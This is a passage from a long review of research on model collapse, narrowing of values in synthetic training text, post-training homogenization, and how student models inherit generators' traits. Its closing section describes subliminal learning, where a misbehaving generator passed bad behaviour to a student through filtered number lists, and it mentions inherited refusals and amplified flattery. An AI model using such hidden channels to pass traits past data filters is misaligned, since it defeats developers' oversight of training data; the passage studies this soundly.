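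In theory, rapidly increasing the amount of synthetic data can also prevent collapse without any human text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that if each generation trains on a fixed number of samples from its predecessor, diversity vanishes with probability one. If the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of generations, the error in the regression model still rises without limit, though very slowly. The error stays bounded only if the number of samples grows faster than that, which soon becomes expensive.

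The language experiment used TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written at a kindergarten reading level, so the "real" data was itself synthetic and had few rare subjects to lose. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did see a loss of detail when they trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to show glasses and accessories. Average error can therefore stay low while uncommon features disappear.

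### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some concern average error on real data, which may rise slightly, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others concern the model's output, such as whether variety falls to zero, rare cases disappear or the model invents things that no real text contains. Another concerns whether extra data still helps as much as it used to.

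Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows model collapse. In one study of image generation, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said it showed collapse being avoided because the error had stopped rising. The *Nature* study also contains a proof about a series of bell curves, each fitted to samples from the one before, in which the distance from the original grows without limit while the variance falls to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the average drifts, not because rare cases are lost.

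They also estimate how long total collapse would take in the simplest model, where each generation copies the frequencies in a finite sample. The expected number of generations is proportional to

D × H

where D is the number of samples per generation and H is the entropy, or variety, of the original distribution. In the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 gave about 110 generations, so a sample of a million would give about 110,000. With the amount of text on the web, Schaeffer and colleagues write, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset.

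That figure describes the final stage, when only one kind of output remains. Rare content can disappear much sooner. The view found in one text in a thousand already had a 37 percent chance of being missing from the first sample of 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average performance will not collapse under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare content. They consider it unclear how much will be lost and how quickly.

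Their forecast gives the most weight to studies in which data accumulates, training sets grow and data quality improves. These assumptions fit the history of large models well. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the paper is not a neutral party's assessment of that study.

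### Why a small synthetic share can still matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in human-written text does not remove the problem. They also study linear regression, but their synthetic data follows a slightly different rule from the real data. The error on real data then has three parts:

error ≈ B + V + ζ

B and V are the usual errors from an imperfect method and a limited sample, and both shrink as the dataset grows. The extra term ζ comes from the mismatch between synthetic and real data. With ample data, it approaches s²·m, where s is the synthetic share and m is the size of the mismatch, so it reaches zero only if the synthetic share does. According to the paper's summary, even 1 percent of synthetic data can therefore stop larger training sets from improving a model. Experiments with GPT-2 models trained on short stories written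 by Mixtral support this.

ζ scales with the square of the synthetic share. At 1 percent synthetic data, ζ is one ten-thousandth of its value for fully synthetic data. At 10 percent it is one hundredth, and at 40 percent about one sixth. Even a tiny synthetic share limits improvement, but the effect may be too small for a developer to notice.

This result is compatible with the accumulation proof because they rest on different assumptions about errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each model's errors are random, so errors from different generations partly cancel out. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a lasting difference between synthetic and real data, which averaging does not remove. For example, if a generator omits a view half the time when people would have expressed it, it will omit that view at the same rate in another trillion tokens.

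*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) takes a position between the two, using a simple statistical model of language. In that model, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse. Adding real data keeps later generations close to the original only if the developer carefully limits the amount of synthetic data.

### Temperature and random seeds

One source of lasting difference is the temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous a model's word choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability that it learned. Below 1, it picks probable tokens more often than it learned to and improbable ones less often. Each probability q becomes

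q^(1/T) / (sum of all the q^(1/T))

where T is the temperature. If this rule applied directly to a choice between a view held in 1 percent of texts and its alternative, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the view to 0.14 percent. If a second model learned that rate and also wrote at 0.7, the view would fall below 0.01 percent. A larger sample would not help, because chance plays no part in the reduction. A human-written share of 10 percent would stop the fall, but only at about 0.1 percent, a tenth of the original rate. In reality the temperature acts on single tokens, so its effect on whole views is less direct.

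Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with accumulating data in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of language model, on a few novels and then on its own output. Its error on other novels rose about 90 times as fast per generation at a temperature of 0.7 as at 1. This conflicts with the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found no harm from accumulation even at 0.3. The difference may come from the number of generations or from the text, since novels are much more varied than the kindergarten stories Gerstgrasser and colleagues used. Both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones.

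As a remedy, Benati and colleagues train the model on some of its own high-temperature output, which preserves improbable choices. This stabilised the LSTM. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, it halved the perplexity after 15 generations from about 1,960 to 980, but both figures are very poor.

Some dramatic results in this field may be software artefacts. A computer derives its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed. Liu and Han found in *Break Step* (2026) that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, makes the same random draws for every prompt in a batch if the user sets one seed. If the next generation uses that seed too, the draws favour the same words again, and each round of training makes those words more likely.

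Liu and Han ran self-training loops with models of 1 billion to 4 billion parameters and measured the share of four-word sequences in the output that were unique. With one reused seed, the unique share in a StableLM model fell from 98 to 15 percent in three generations. With a new seed for each generation and no other change, it was still 95 percent. Seven models lost diversity quickly under the reused seed, and all seven stayed at 98 percent or higher when each prompt had its own seed. Liu and Han also found signs of seed reuse in the released data of a peer-reviewed study of model collapse. Seed reuse cannot explain the result in *Nature*, because that experiment generated text with beam search, which makes no random draws.

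Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models that Liu and Han trained on their own output became incoherent within three generations, although their word sequences remained varied. The other five drifted slowly, as the theory predicts.

### Experiments with mixed training text

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, varied the share of synthetic training data from 0 to 50 percent in about 300 training runs. They used models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family trained on identical data. They fine-tuned each model on human-written examples of five tasks, had it write new examples, then fine-tuned it again on a mixture of the two. They deliberately did not check or filter the synthetic examples.

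Performance changed little up to a synthetic share of 20 percent and fell faster from 30 percent. The model with 6.9 billion parameters solved 24.1 percent of grade-school mathematics problems with no synthetic data, 22.8 percent at a 20 percent share, 19.3 percent at 30 percent and 14.2 percent at 50 percent. Its reading comprehension score fell less, from 68.2 to 60.3 at a 50 percent share. Performance declined less in larger models. At a 30 percent share, the smallest model lost 38 percent of its mathematics score and the largest lost 16 percent.

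These thresholds are uncertain. The paper reports 19.3 percent in one place and 23.8 percent in another for the same model, task, share and round, and the higher figure would make the drop at 30 percent negligible. It also describes the *Nature* study as work on image generation, although that study's main experiment used a language model. The model tested here fails three quarters of the mathematics problems, so it probably writes many wrong solutions. Because nobody checked these solutions before training, the results reveal little about what happens when developers discard the wrong ones.

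A much larger study from Meta, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), looked at pretraining. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to either rephrase web pages or write new textbook chapters. This synthetic text made up 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent of the training data, and the rest was ordinary web text. The researchers then measured how well the trained models predicted human-written text from a wide range of sources.

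Rephrased text caused no collapse. Alone, it worked about as well as web text, and a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster in large runs. Training on textbooks alone gave clearly higher error than web text, and a mixture with 67 percent textbooks was also worse. A mixture with 33 percent textbooks eventually beat web text, though this advantage seemed to shrink as the models grew. Kang and colleagues think the textbook results match the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

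The difference between the two kinds of text is consistent with the calculation at the start. Unlike a rephrased page, a textbook generated from a topic is based mostly on what the generator learned in training, so subjects that rarely appear in the generator's output will be scarce in the textbook.

Kang and colleagues put the best share of rephrased text at about 30 percent, well below the 60 to 80 percent that worked best for Niklaus and colleagues. Niklaus and colleagues used question-heavy benchmarks, which may favour synthetic formats, while Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict varied human writing. A developer who chooses the mixture by benchmark score may therefore use more synthetic text than is best for matching how people write.

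### Verification as a remedy

Filtering a model's output before training on it can add information that the model lacks. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates data, an outside verifier (a person or a better model) accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items.

In one experiment, researchers trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The digits degenerated unless a verifier accepted or rejected each image, in which case they became sharp and looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier had to have more information about digits than the first model did, and each decision to accept or reject an image passed on a little of that information.

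Yi and colleagues also proved that, in linear regression, the model eventually moves to the centre of the verifier's knowledge and stays there. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. Verification thus stops the random drift of unfiltered training but makes the result depend on the verifier.

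Filtering synthetic text with a verifier is usually harmless for arithmetic, because a program that checks answers accepts any correct one. For most writing, the verifier needs an example or standard of good text, which may be incomplete. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for institutions such as hospitals, which each hold only part of the relevant data and cannot share it. A hospital that keeps only synthetic records resembling those of its own patients will discard accurate records of the kinds of patients it seldom sees.

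Their proof starts from the accumulation setting, with data that follows a bell curve. If each generation adds a random sample of 100 points, later models keep about 98 percent of the original variance indefinitely. Qiao and colleagues then add a selection step, which keeps only the points that score best against a fixed target. The average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though all the old data remains. After t generations, the variance is at most of the order of

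t^(−ψ)

where ψ is a positive number that depends on the selection. If ψ were 0.5, for example, the variance would fall to about a tenth after 100 generations. The loss is fast at first and then slows.

The proof assumes that no new human-written data arrives and that the target never changes, so commercial training need not follow the same course. But the mechanism does not depend on either assumption. A filter that selects for familiar text removes unfamiliar text in the first round, whether that text is wrong or merely unusual. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of rare text in their experiments by letting several institutions build a common reference without exchanging their raw data. For a general chatbot, the equivalent would be to judge synthetic text against a broad range of human writing. Filtering can also favour a particular disposition, such as flattery.

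Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose a filter trained to pull each generation back towards the original data. They prove that the filter can prevent collapse without ever-larger samples if it meets certain conditions. Those conditions require examples already labelled as good, so the filter still depends on an earlier judgement of what is good.

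### The closest match to actual practice

Kang and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles the documented use of synthetic text in pretraining. Developers such as Arcee mix rephrased pages with human-written ones and train a new model once on the result. They keep the original human-written pages, so each round of rephrasing can start again from them. The long chains of models in the *Nature* study, which used little or no human text, are a poor guide to this practice.

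Chains do exist, however. SK Telecom's A.X K2 probably learned in part from pages that Qwen3 had rewritten, and Qwen3 had itself trained on synthetic text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses such networks mathematically. In its setting, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model learned only from stable sources. When models rephrase existing text, human-written seed pages help provide that stability. A chain in which each model writes freely from its own knowledge would be much less stable.

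Accumulation is the better comparison for web crawls, because model-written pages join the human-written ones and developers train on a filtered selection of both. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, average error seems to level off when models train on samples from such a growing pool, but nobody has proved that it must. The leading developers also hold crawls from before chatbots became common, so they can keep older human writing in their training data. Those archives contain nothing about later events. If reputable news sites block crawlers from new articles while model-written pages multiply, the human-written share will fall fastest for recent subjects.

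Self-training on mathematics and code most closely resembles Yi and colleagues' loop, because programs check the answers over many rounds. These checks help keep the answers correct, but they don't preserve unusual ways of solving a problem unless the developer also rewards variety.

Under these conditions, a general breakdown in quality looks unlikely, and chance losses should be small for any subject with plenty of text. The more serious risk to rare content is that generators and filters consistently omit it, which can cause losses without many rounds of training on model output. Suppose 40 percent of the training text is synthetic and the generator drops a view from half the texts that would otherwise contain it. A view found in 1 percent of human-written texts would then appear in 0.8 percent of the mixture, a loss of one fifth in a single round. Most of these experiments measured perplexity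 or benchmark scores, which a change that small would hardly affect.

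## Whether the range of values narrows

The range of values in a model's training text can shrink in two ways. Legal limits can remove some kinds of human writing and leave others. Synthetic text can replace many people's positions with the ones a generator model usually produces, and this could happen even if every publisher made its archive free to use.

### Skew in the human-written text that remains

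The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in 2018 that copyright makes AI systems more biased. She said developers who fear lawsuits train on data that is easy to get and legally safe, which she called "biased, low-friction data". One of her examples is the Enron emails, which US regulators published after the Texas energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal. Researchers have long used them as a sample of ordinary English, though most of the writers worked for Enron. Books old enough to be out of copyright reflect the attitudes of a century ago, and Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse, has mostly male editors. Levendowski wanted courts to treat training as fair use so that developers could choose better sources.

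The largest developers copied the open web and, in some cases, millions of pirated books, contrary to what this argument would predict. The argument fits better where a developer relies on openly licensed text, as Pleias did when it based its SYNTH dataset on Wikipedia articles.

Crawler blocks could skew crawled web data in a similar way, because reputable news sites use them far more than misinformation sites do. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, compared with 0.77 for misinformation sites. Suppose a tenth of the news sites in a crawl spread misinformation. If every site that bars at least one AI crawler dropped out (60 percent of reputable sites and 9 percent of misinformation sites), the misinformation share would double to 20 percent.

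That is close to a worst case, since many sites bar some crawlers and admit others. In the same study, only 16.9 percent of reputable sites and 9.8 percent of misinformation sites blocked two Anthropic crawlers, with or without a matching rule in robots.txt. In the same example, those rates would raise the misinformation share from 10 to about 11 percent. Archives, licences and quality filters would reduce the effect further. The study trained no models, and a site's reliability is weak evidence of its moral or political position, so the effect on values remains a guess.

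The open web was already skewed before sites began blocking crawlers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the variety of model output, reports that models' values tend to match those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It attributes this partly to unequal participation in the internet. Even if developers won every copyright case, they would still lack the opinions of people who never wrote online.

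### Bias in synthetic text

Synthetic text can narrow opinions as well as wording. *EPSVec* (2026) compared IMDb film reviews with reviews written by instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. The models used far fewer openings than people did. A classifier trained on real reviews also sorted the synthetic ones into positive and negative much more easily. The models tended to write reviews that were plainly one or the other, while people often mix praise with complaint.

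In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) gave nine models descriptions of 2,100 human-written news articles and used the models to generate 56,700 synthetic articles. Unlike the base models, the instruction-tuned models showed a consistent political bias. Part of the evidence comes from language models acting as judges, which also showed political bias.

Neither comparison shows whether a model becomes more biased by training on such text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this for gender stereotypes. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, on 27,752 human-written professional biographies spread evenly over 28 occupations. The model then wrote a new set of biographies, which became the training text for the next round, and so on for five rounds.

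The researchers generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so nearly half of each text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it received three real biographies and wrote a new one. The researchers also varied whether they kept training the same model or went back to an earlier copy in each round. For comparison, they trained another model repeatedly on the human-written biographies alone.

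To measure bias, they showed each model real biographies that it had not seen and asked it to choose between two occupations, such as nurse and physician. They then calculated

gap = √[(1/28) · Σ (Mᵢ − Wᵢ)²]

where Mᵢ and Wᵢ are the percentages of men and women in occupation i whom the model identified correctly. The gap is zero if the model does equally well for men and women in every occupation. The table starts after the first training on human-written text.

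| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, earlier copy | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, earlier copy | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

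The gap stayed roughly level when the training text was human-written and was larger in every synthetic series, so repeated training alone does not explain the increase. Some changes followed familiar stereotypes. With seeded generation and the same model throughout, the model went from recognising female nurses 9 percentage points better than male ones to 43 points better. But the results are noisy. In that series, the gap for physicians went from 15 points to 29, 15, 5, 44 and then 12. In one few-shot series, the overall gap nearly returned to its starting point as the model became worse at the task.

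Proskurina and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that bias rises before the usual signs of model collapse appear. They cite improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become more predictable. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 42 to 32 in the seeded series with the same model, but they also fell to 35 with human-written text. On a separate stereotype test, SoFA, the bias score doubled, but the paper gives no human-only result for comparison.

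The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that synthetic text can strengthen a stereotype in a very small model. It did not measure moral or political positions, and the training set had only about two million tokens.

### Why the studies of amplification disagree

There is little direct evidence on political bias. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which political bias grew over successive rounds of training in GPT-2, a model from 2019. In the paper's own experiments with newer models, traits rarely grew in this way. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about human nature and pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and trained each new generation on its predecessor's output. When that output consisted of documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

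The traits grew reliably only in preference tuning, when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. This growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model each time. None of the seven traits was a position on a contested political question, so these results do not directly contradict the GPT-2 study.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) goes further, citing an experiment by two Brown University researchers for the view that training on synthetic data at best passes biases on without magnifying them. That experiment, reported in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025), studied only a shortcut in reasoning, with no social or political content. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model taking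 this shortcut answers yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first, and so accepts that "the lawyer saw the doctor" follows from "the doctor saw the lawyer".

The researchers trained versions of Llama 2 on human-written examples and then on up to 73,080 synthetic ones. They expected the models to rely more on the shortcut, but this clearly happened from only one of six starting points. Pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first were about twice as common in the synthetic data. However, "yes" was the right label for 92 percent of those pairs, compared with 90 percent in the human-written data. The shortcut was therefore hardly more reliable than before, which helps to explain the result. When the researchers selected synthetic examples in which the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the trick questions fell towards zero.

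A simple calculation shows how both results can be right. Let g₀ be the strength of a bias in human-written text, a the human-written share of each round's training text, and r the factor by which a generator exaggerates the bias it learned. The bias in the next round is then

gₜ₊₁ = a·g₀ + (1 − a)·r·gₜ

If r is 1, the bias stays the same. If r is 1.2 and half the text is human-written, the bias grows by 10 percent in the first round, which a noisy test could miss, and eventually settles 25 percent above its original level. At the same r with only 10 percent human-written text, it keeps growing until it reaches a natural ceiling. Zhang and Pavlick ran one round with a generator whose r was close to 1 for that shortcut. The biographies went through five rounds, and the generator that produced them probably exaggerated the link between gender and occupation. Neither study gives a value of r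 for political opinions, and r may differ between topics and generators.

### Similarity between different companies' models

If many developers use the same few generators, their models could also become more like one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. The average score for two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from OpenAI in the United States, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The researchers suggested shared data sources and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes but did not test either.

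Schaeffer and colleagues showed that these similarity scores are less striking than they look, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a style, and so score highly even if their ideas differ. In the Hivemind data, pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did, so some similarity remains unexplained. Judging whether that is unusual would require a comparison with human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts but suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

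Phone-case advertisements reveal little about values, but two studies from 2026 examined values directly. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models responded to 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models. The 47 people in the study differed substantially from one another, but on average they ranked the values in much the same order as the models.

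In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They asked each model 150,000 questions and placed models and people on the same ten scales, such as tradition, power and self-direction. Most models were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. This can be consistent with the previous study, because models can rank values in the same order as people and still express some of them much more strongly. The two studies also used very different human samples.

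Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the population of any country. That comparison is a little unfair, because one person answering the survey repeatedly would also vary less than a country. Models from different companies also clustered together, which is better evidence of a narrow range. Closed models clustered more tightly than open ones. The researchers attribute this to developers' alignment practices, but comparing finished models with people cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of the text used earlier in training.

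### Post-training as a rival cause

Post-training could produce such similarity without any synthetic text in pretraining. It rewards answers that raters prefer or reward models score highly, and many developers reward the same polite, cautious style. The best evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers labelled none of its pretraining sources as synthetic and released copies of the model from every later training stage.

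*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, three post-trained versions of the same base model. The developers trained Think on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from an early version of Think and was trained on data from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. RL-Zero learned only from rewards, without example answers. The researchers asked each version the same questions 16 times and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied, as a percentage of the variation in the base model's answers.

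| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from example answers | −62 | −38 | not used |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety that remained | 38 | 34 | 93 |

On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think's answers lost 78 percent of their variety. They still contradicted one another fairly often, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected different positions or confusion. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less, which suggests that its positions narrowed along with its wording. Some of the loss in variety was an improvement. On one set of programming problems, most of the decline came from removing wrong answers.

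These results support the objection that post-training narrows models pretrained on human-written text. Synthetic text may still be partly responsible, because the largest losses came with example answers that models wrote. RL-Zero, which had no such examples, lost very little, but it also skipped preference tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of who wrote the examples from the effect of the training method. The results also do not show whether the synthetic half of Olmo 3's mid-training had already narrowed the base model, because the researchers used that model as their starting point.

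The two causes can also work together. If post-training makes a model's reviews or news articles more uniform, pretraining another model on those texts can spread the narrowing to it.

To separate them, researchers would need to train some base models on web pages in their original wording and others on rephrased versions of the same pages, then ask all the models the same contested questions before any post-training. Any difference in their answers could come only from the pretraining text. Researchers would then give copies of each base model the same kind of post-training, with example answers written by people for some copies and by models for others. Any difference between those copies would show the effect of synthetic examples. Researchers would also need to use several generators and compare the models' answers with those of a large sample of people, to see whether models become like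 one generator or lose range compared with people.

Kang and colleagues already did much of the first half when they trained models to compare rephrased web text with ordinary web text. Testing those models for stereotypes or political positions would cost little compared with training them.

### Variety by design and diversity-washing

Developers can also ask a generator for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers with an identifiable idea. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, though that increase could be due to chance. Prompting seems to have made the most common idea less dominant without clearly adding new ones.

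Long generation runs need more than a good prompt, because the model has no access to what it wrote in earlier batches. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, had a small GPT-5 model write exam questions in 200 batches. By the end, 34 percent of the questions nearly repeated early ones. Their method stores accepted ideas, rejects close matches, discards ideas that the model itself rates as obvious and directs later prompts to neglected categories. In their main comparison, it reduced near-repeats from 5.6 percent to zero. The filter removes what the test counts, so this result is partly built in, but a second similarity measure supported it.

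A developer can also combine generators. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) describes synthetic social media comments from several models, each prompted to address different aspects of a subject. Models trained on these comments performed about as well as models trained on human ones, and often did better on rare categories. Training on both worked best. None of these three studies tested whether the added variety covers the moral or political positions that people hold.

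In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) use the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that makes a dataset look representative without making it so. Their examples are images of faces. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset contains 100,000 synthetic people built from 511 scans, of which only 30 were of Black men. Software can vary the hair, clothing and expression of those 30 almost without limit, but it cannot add the faces of people who were never scanned. Whitney and Norman call this statistical diversity without representational diversity.

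Personas raise the same problem for text. A developer can prompt a generator to write as a retired Nigerian nurse or a Polish farmer, and in 2024 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent compiled a billion such personas from web text. The model still relies on what it learned about nurses and farmers, much of it from text by other people. In a 2024 study, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer US election survey questions in the role of different respondents, and its answers varied less than those of the real respondents.

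Adding languages has a similar limit. If a model translates an American's forum post into Korean, the training set gains Korean text, but the opinion is still the American's. A post by a Korean writer adds a new position, which a generator can then rephrase or translate. Designing for variety therefore works best when the seed text comes from the people whose views are missing, which depends on whether developers can get that text. If they can, a basic check is to compare the spread of the synthetic answers with the spread of answers in a survey of the group being represented.

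## How models take on the dispositions of the models that wrote their data

A student model trained on synthetic text can also come to resemble the particular model that wrote it. It may imitate opinions, refusals and phrases that are visible in the text, or pick up a trait that no reader would notice there. If developers keep only the outputs that a scorer prefers, a slight preference can grow from one generation of models to the next.

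### Copied names, habits and opinions

Some models name the wrong company when asked who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models did this, most often naming OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) also found that models that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A model trained on thousands of answers in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT will tend to do the same, unless later training corrects it.

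The name a model gives for itself is a poor measure of how much it has learned from another model. The web is full of chatbot transcripts, so a developer can collect them without meaning to distil anything, and a model trained on them may give another model's name. A model can also learn a great deal from another without taking its name. Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT output, yet according to *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), it mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, as its developer. Developers can find a company's name with a text search, but a manner of answering is much harder to find and delete.

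Models trained on another model's answers easily pick up its style. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the new models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models had copied its confident style and gained little of its factual knowledge. Models can also pick up a tendency to refuse requests. In the same year, the developer Eric Hartford removed ChatGPT's refusals and moral advice from the dataset used to train a model called WizardLM and retrained the model, which then refused far less.

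Student models can also copy how their teachers work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding model trained on recordings of Claude fixing software. The student used every type of action that Claude used, but concentrated on fewer of them. The paper suggests that this copying could improve a student's success rate, but its evidence is weak. Successful attempts shared 20.4 percent of Claude's patterns of tool use, and failed attempts shared 19.3 percent.

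The evidence on opinions is harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations and Alpaca answers, which came from different models, and the two datasets moved a model's stance on immigration differently. But the datasets also contain different questions, so the model that generated the data may not be the only cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites research in which Chinese models tended to take American centre-left positions, except on censored topics. Training on American models' output would explain this, but so would training on the English-language web.

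Developers can filter out opinions stated in training data, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested answers that stated none. For each of several datasets, the researchers fine-tuned students on a generator's answers to 5,000 task questions, with no explicit opinions about demographic groups. The students still took on the generator's preferences between such groups, and this held for every dataset, student model and demographic attribute the researchers tested. *Imprinting* (2026) also reports that distillation can shift a student's behaviour, and it rules out the explanation that students simply copy bad answers. Some of its generators were trained to accept harm and others to avoid it, but all answered the same science and technology questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers.

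### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from text that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment had five steps:

1. They gave a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, saying that it loved owls.
2. They asked this generator to continue short lists of numbers with a few more numbers of at most three digits.
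3. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. When Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a generator to behave badly in many situations, a student trained on its number lists also misbehaved, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

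#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose the generator is a copy of the student whose parameters have shifted by a small amount Δ, which gives it the trait. On any prompt, its output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each parameter. One small training step on these outputs changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the original shift is

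Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the generator. If their outputs differ at all, it moves at least partly towards the generator, whatever the prompts are about. A student that started from other parameters would have a different J, so the calculation would no longer produce a square and the guarantee would not hold. The theorem covers only one small step on the generator's complete outputs, so it does not predict how strong the effect will be after long training on sampled text.

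In the original experiments, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined this limit more closely in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They varied whether the generator and the student started from the same random parameters and whether both saw their pretraining text in the same order. They counted a run as transfer if the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did.

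| What the two models shared | Runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97 percent | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47 percent | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text only | 16 percent | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19 percent | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it was usually tiny. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer depends on how far pretraining has progressed. It was weak in copies of the models saved early in pretraining and later rose sharply, at a point that differed between models.

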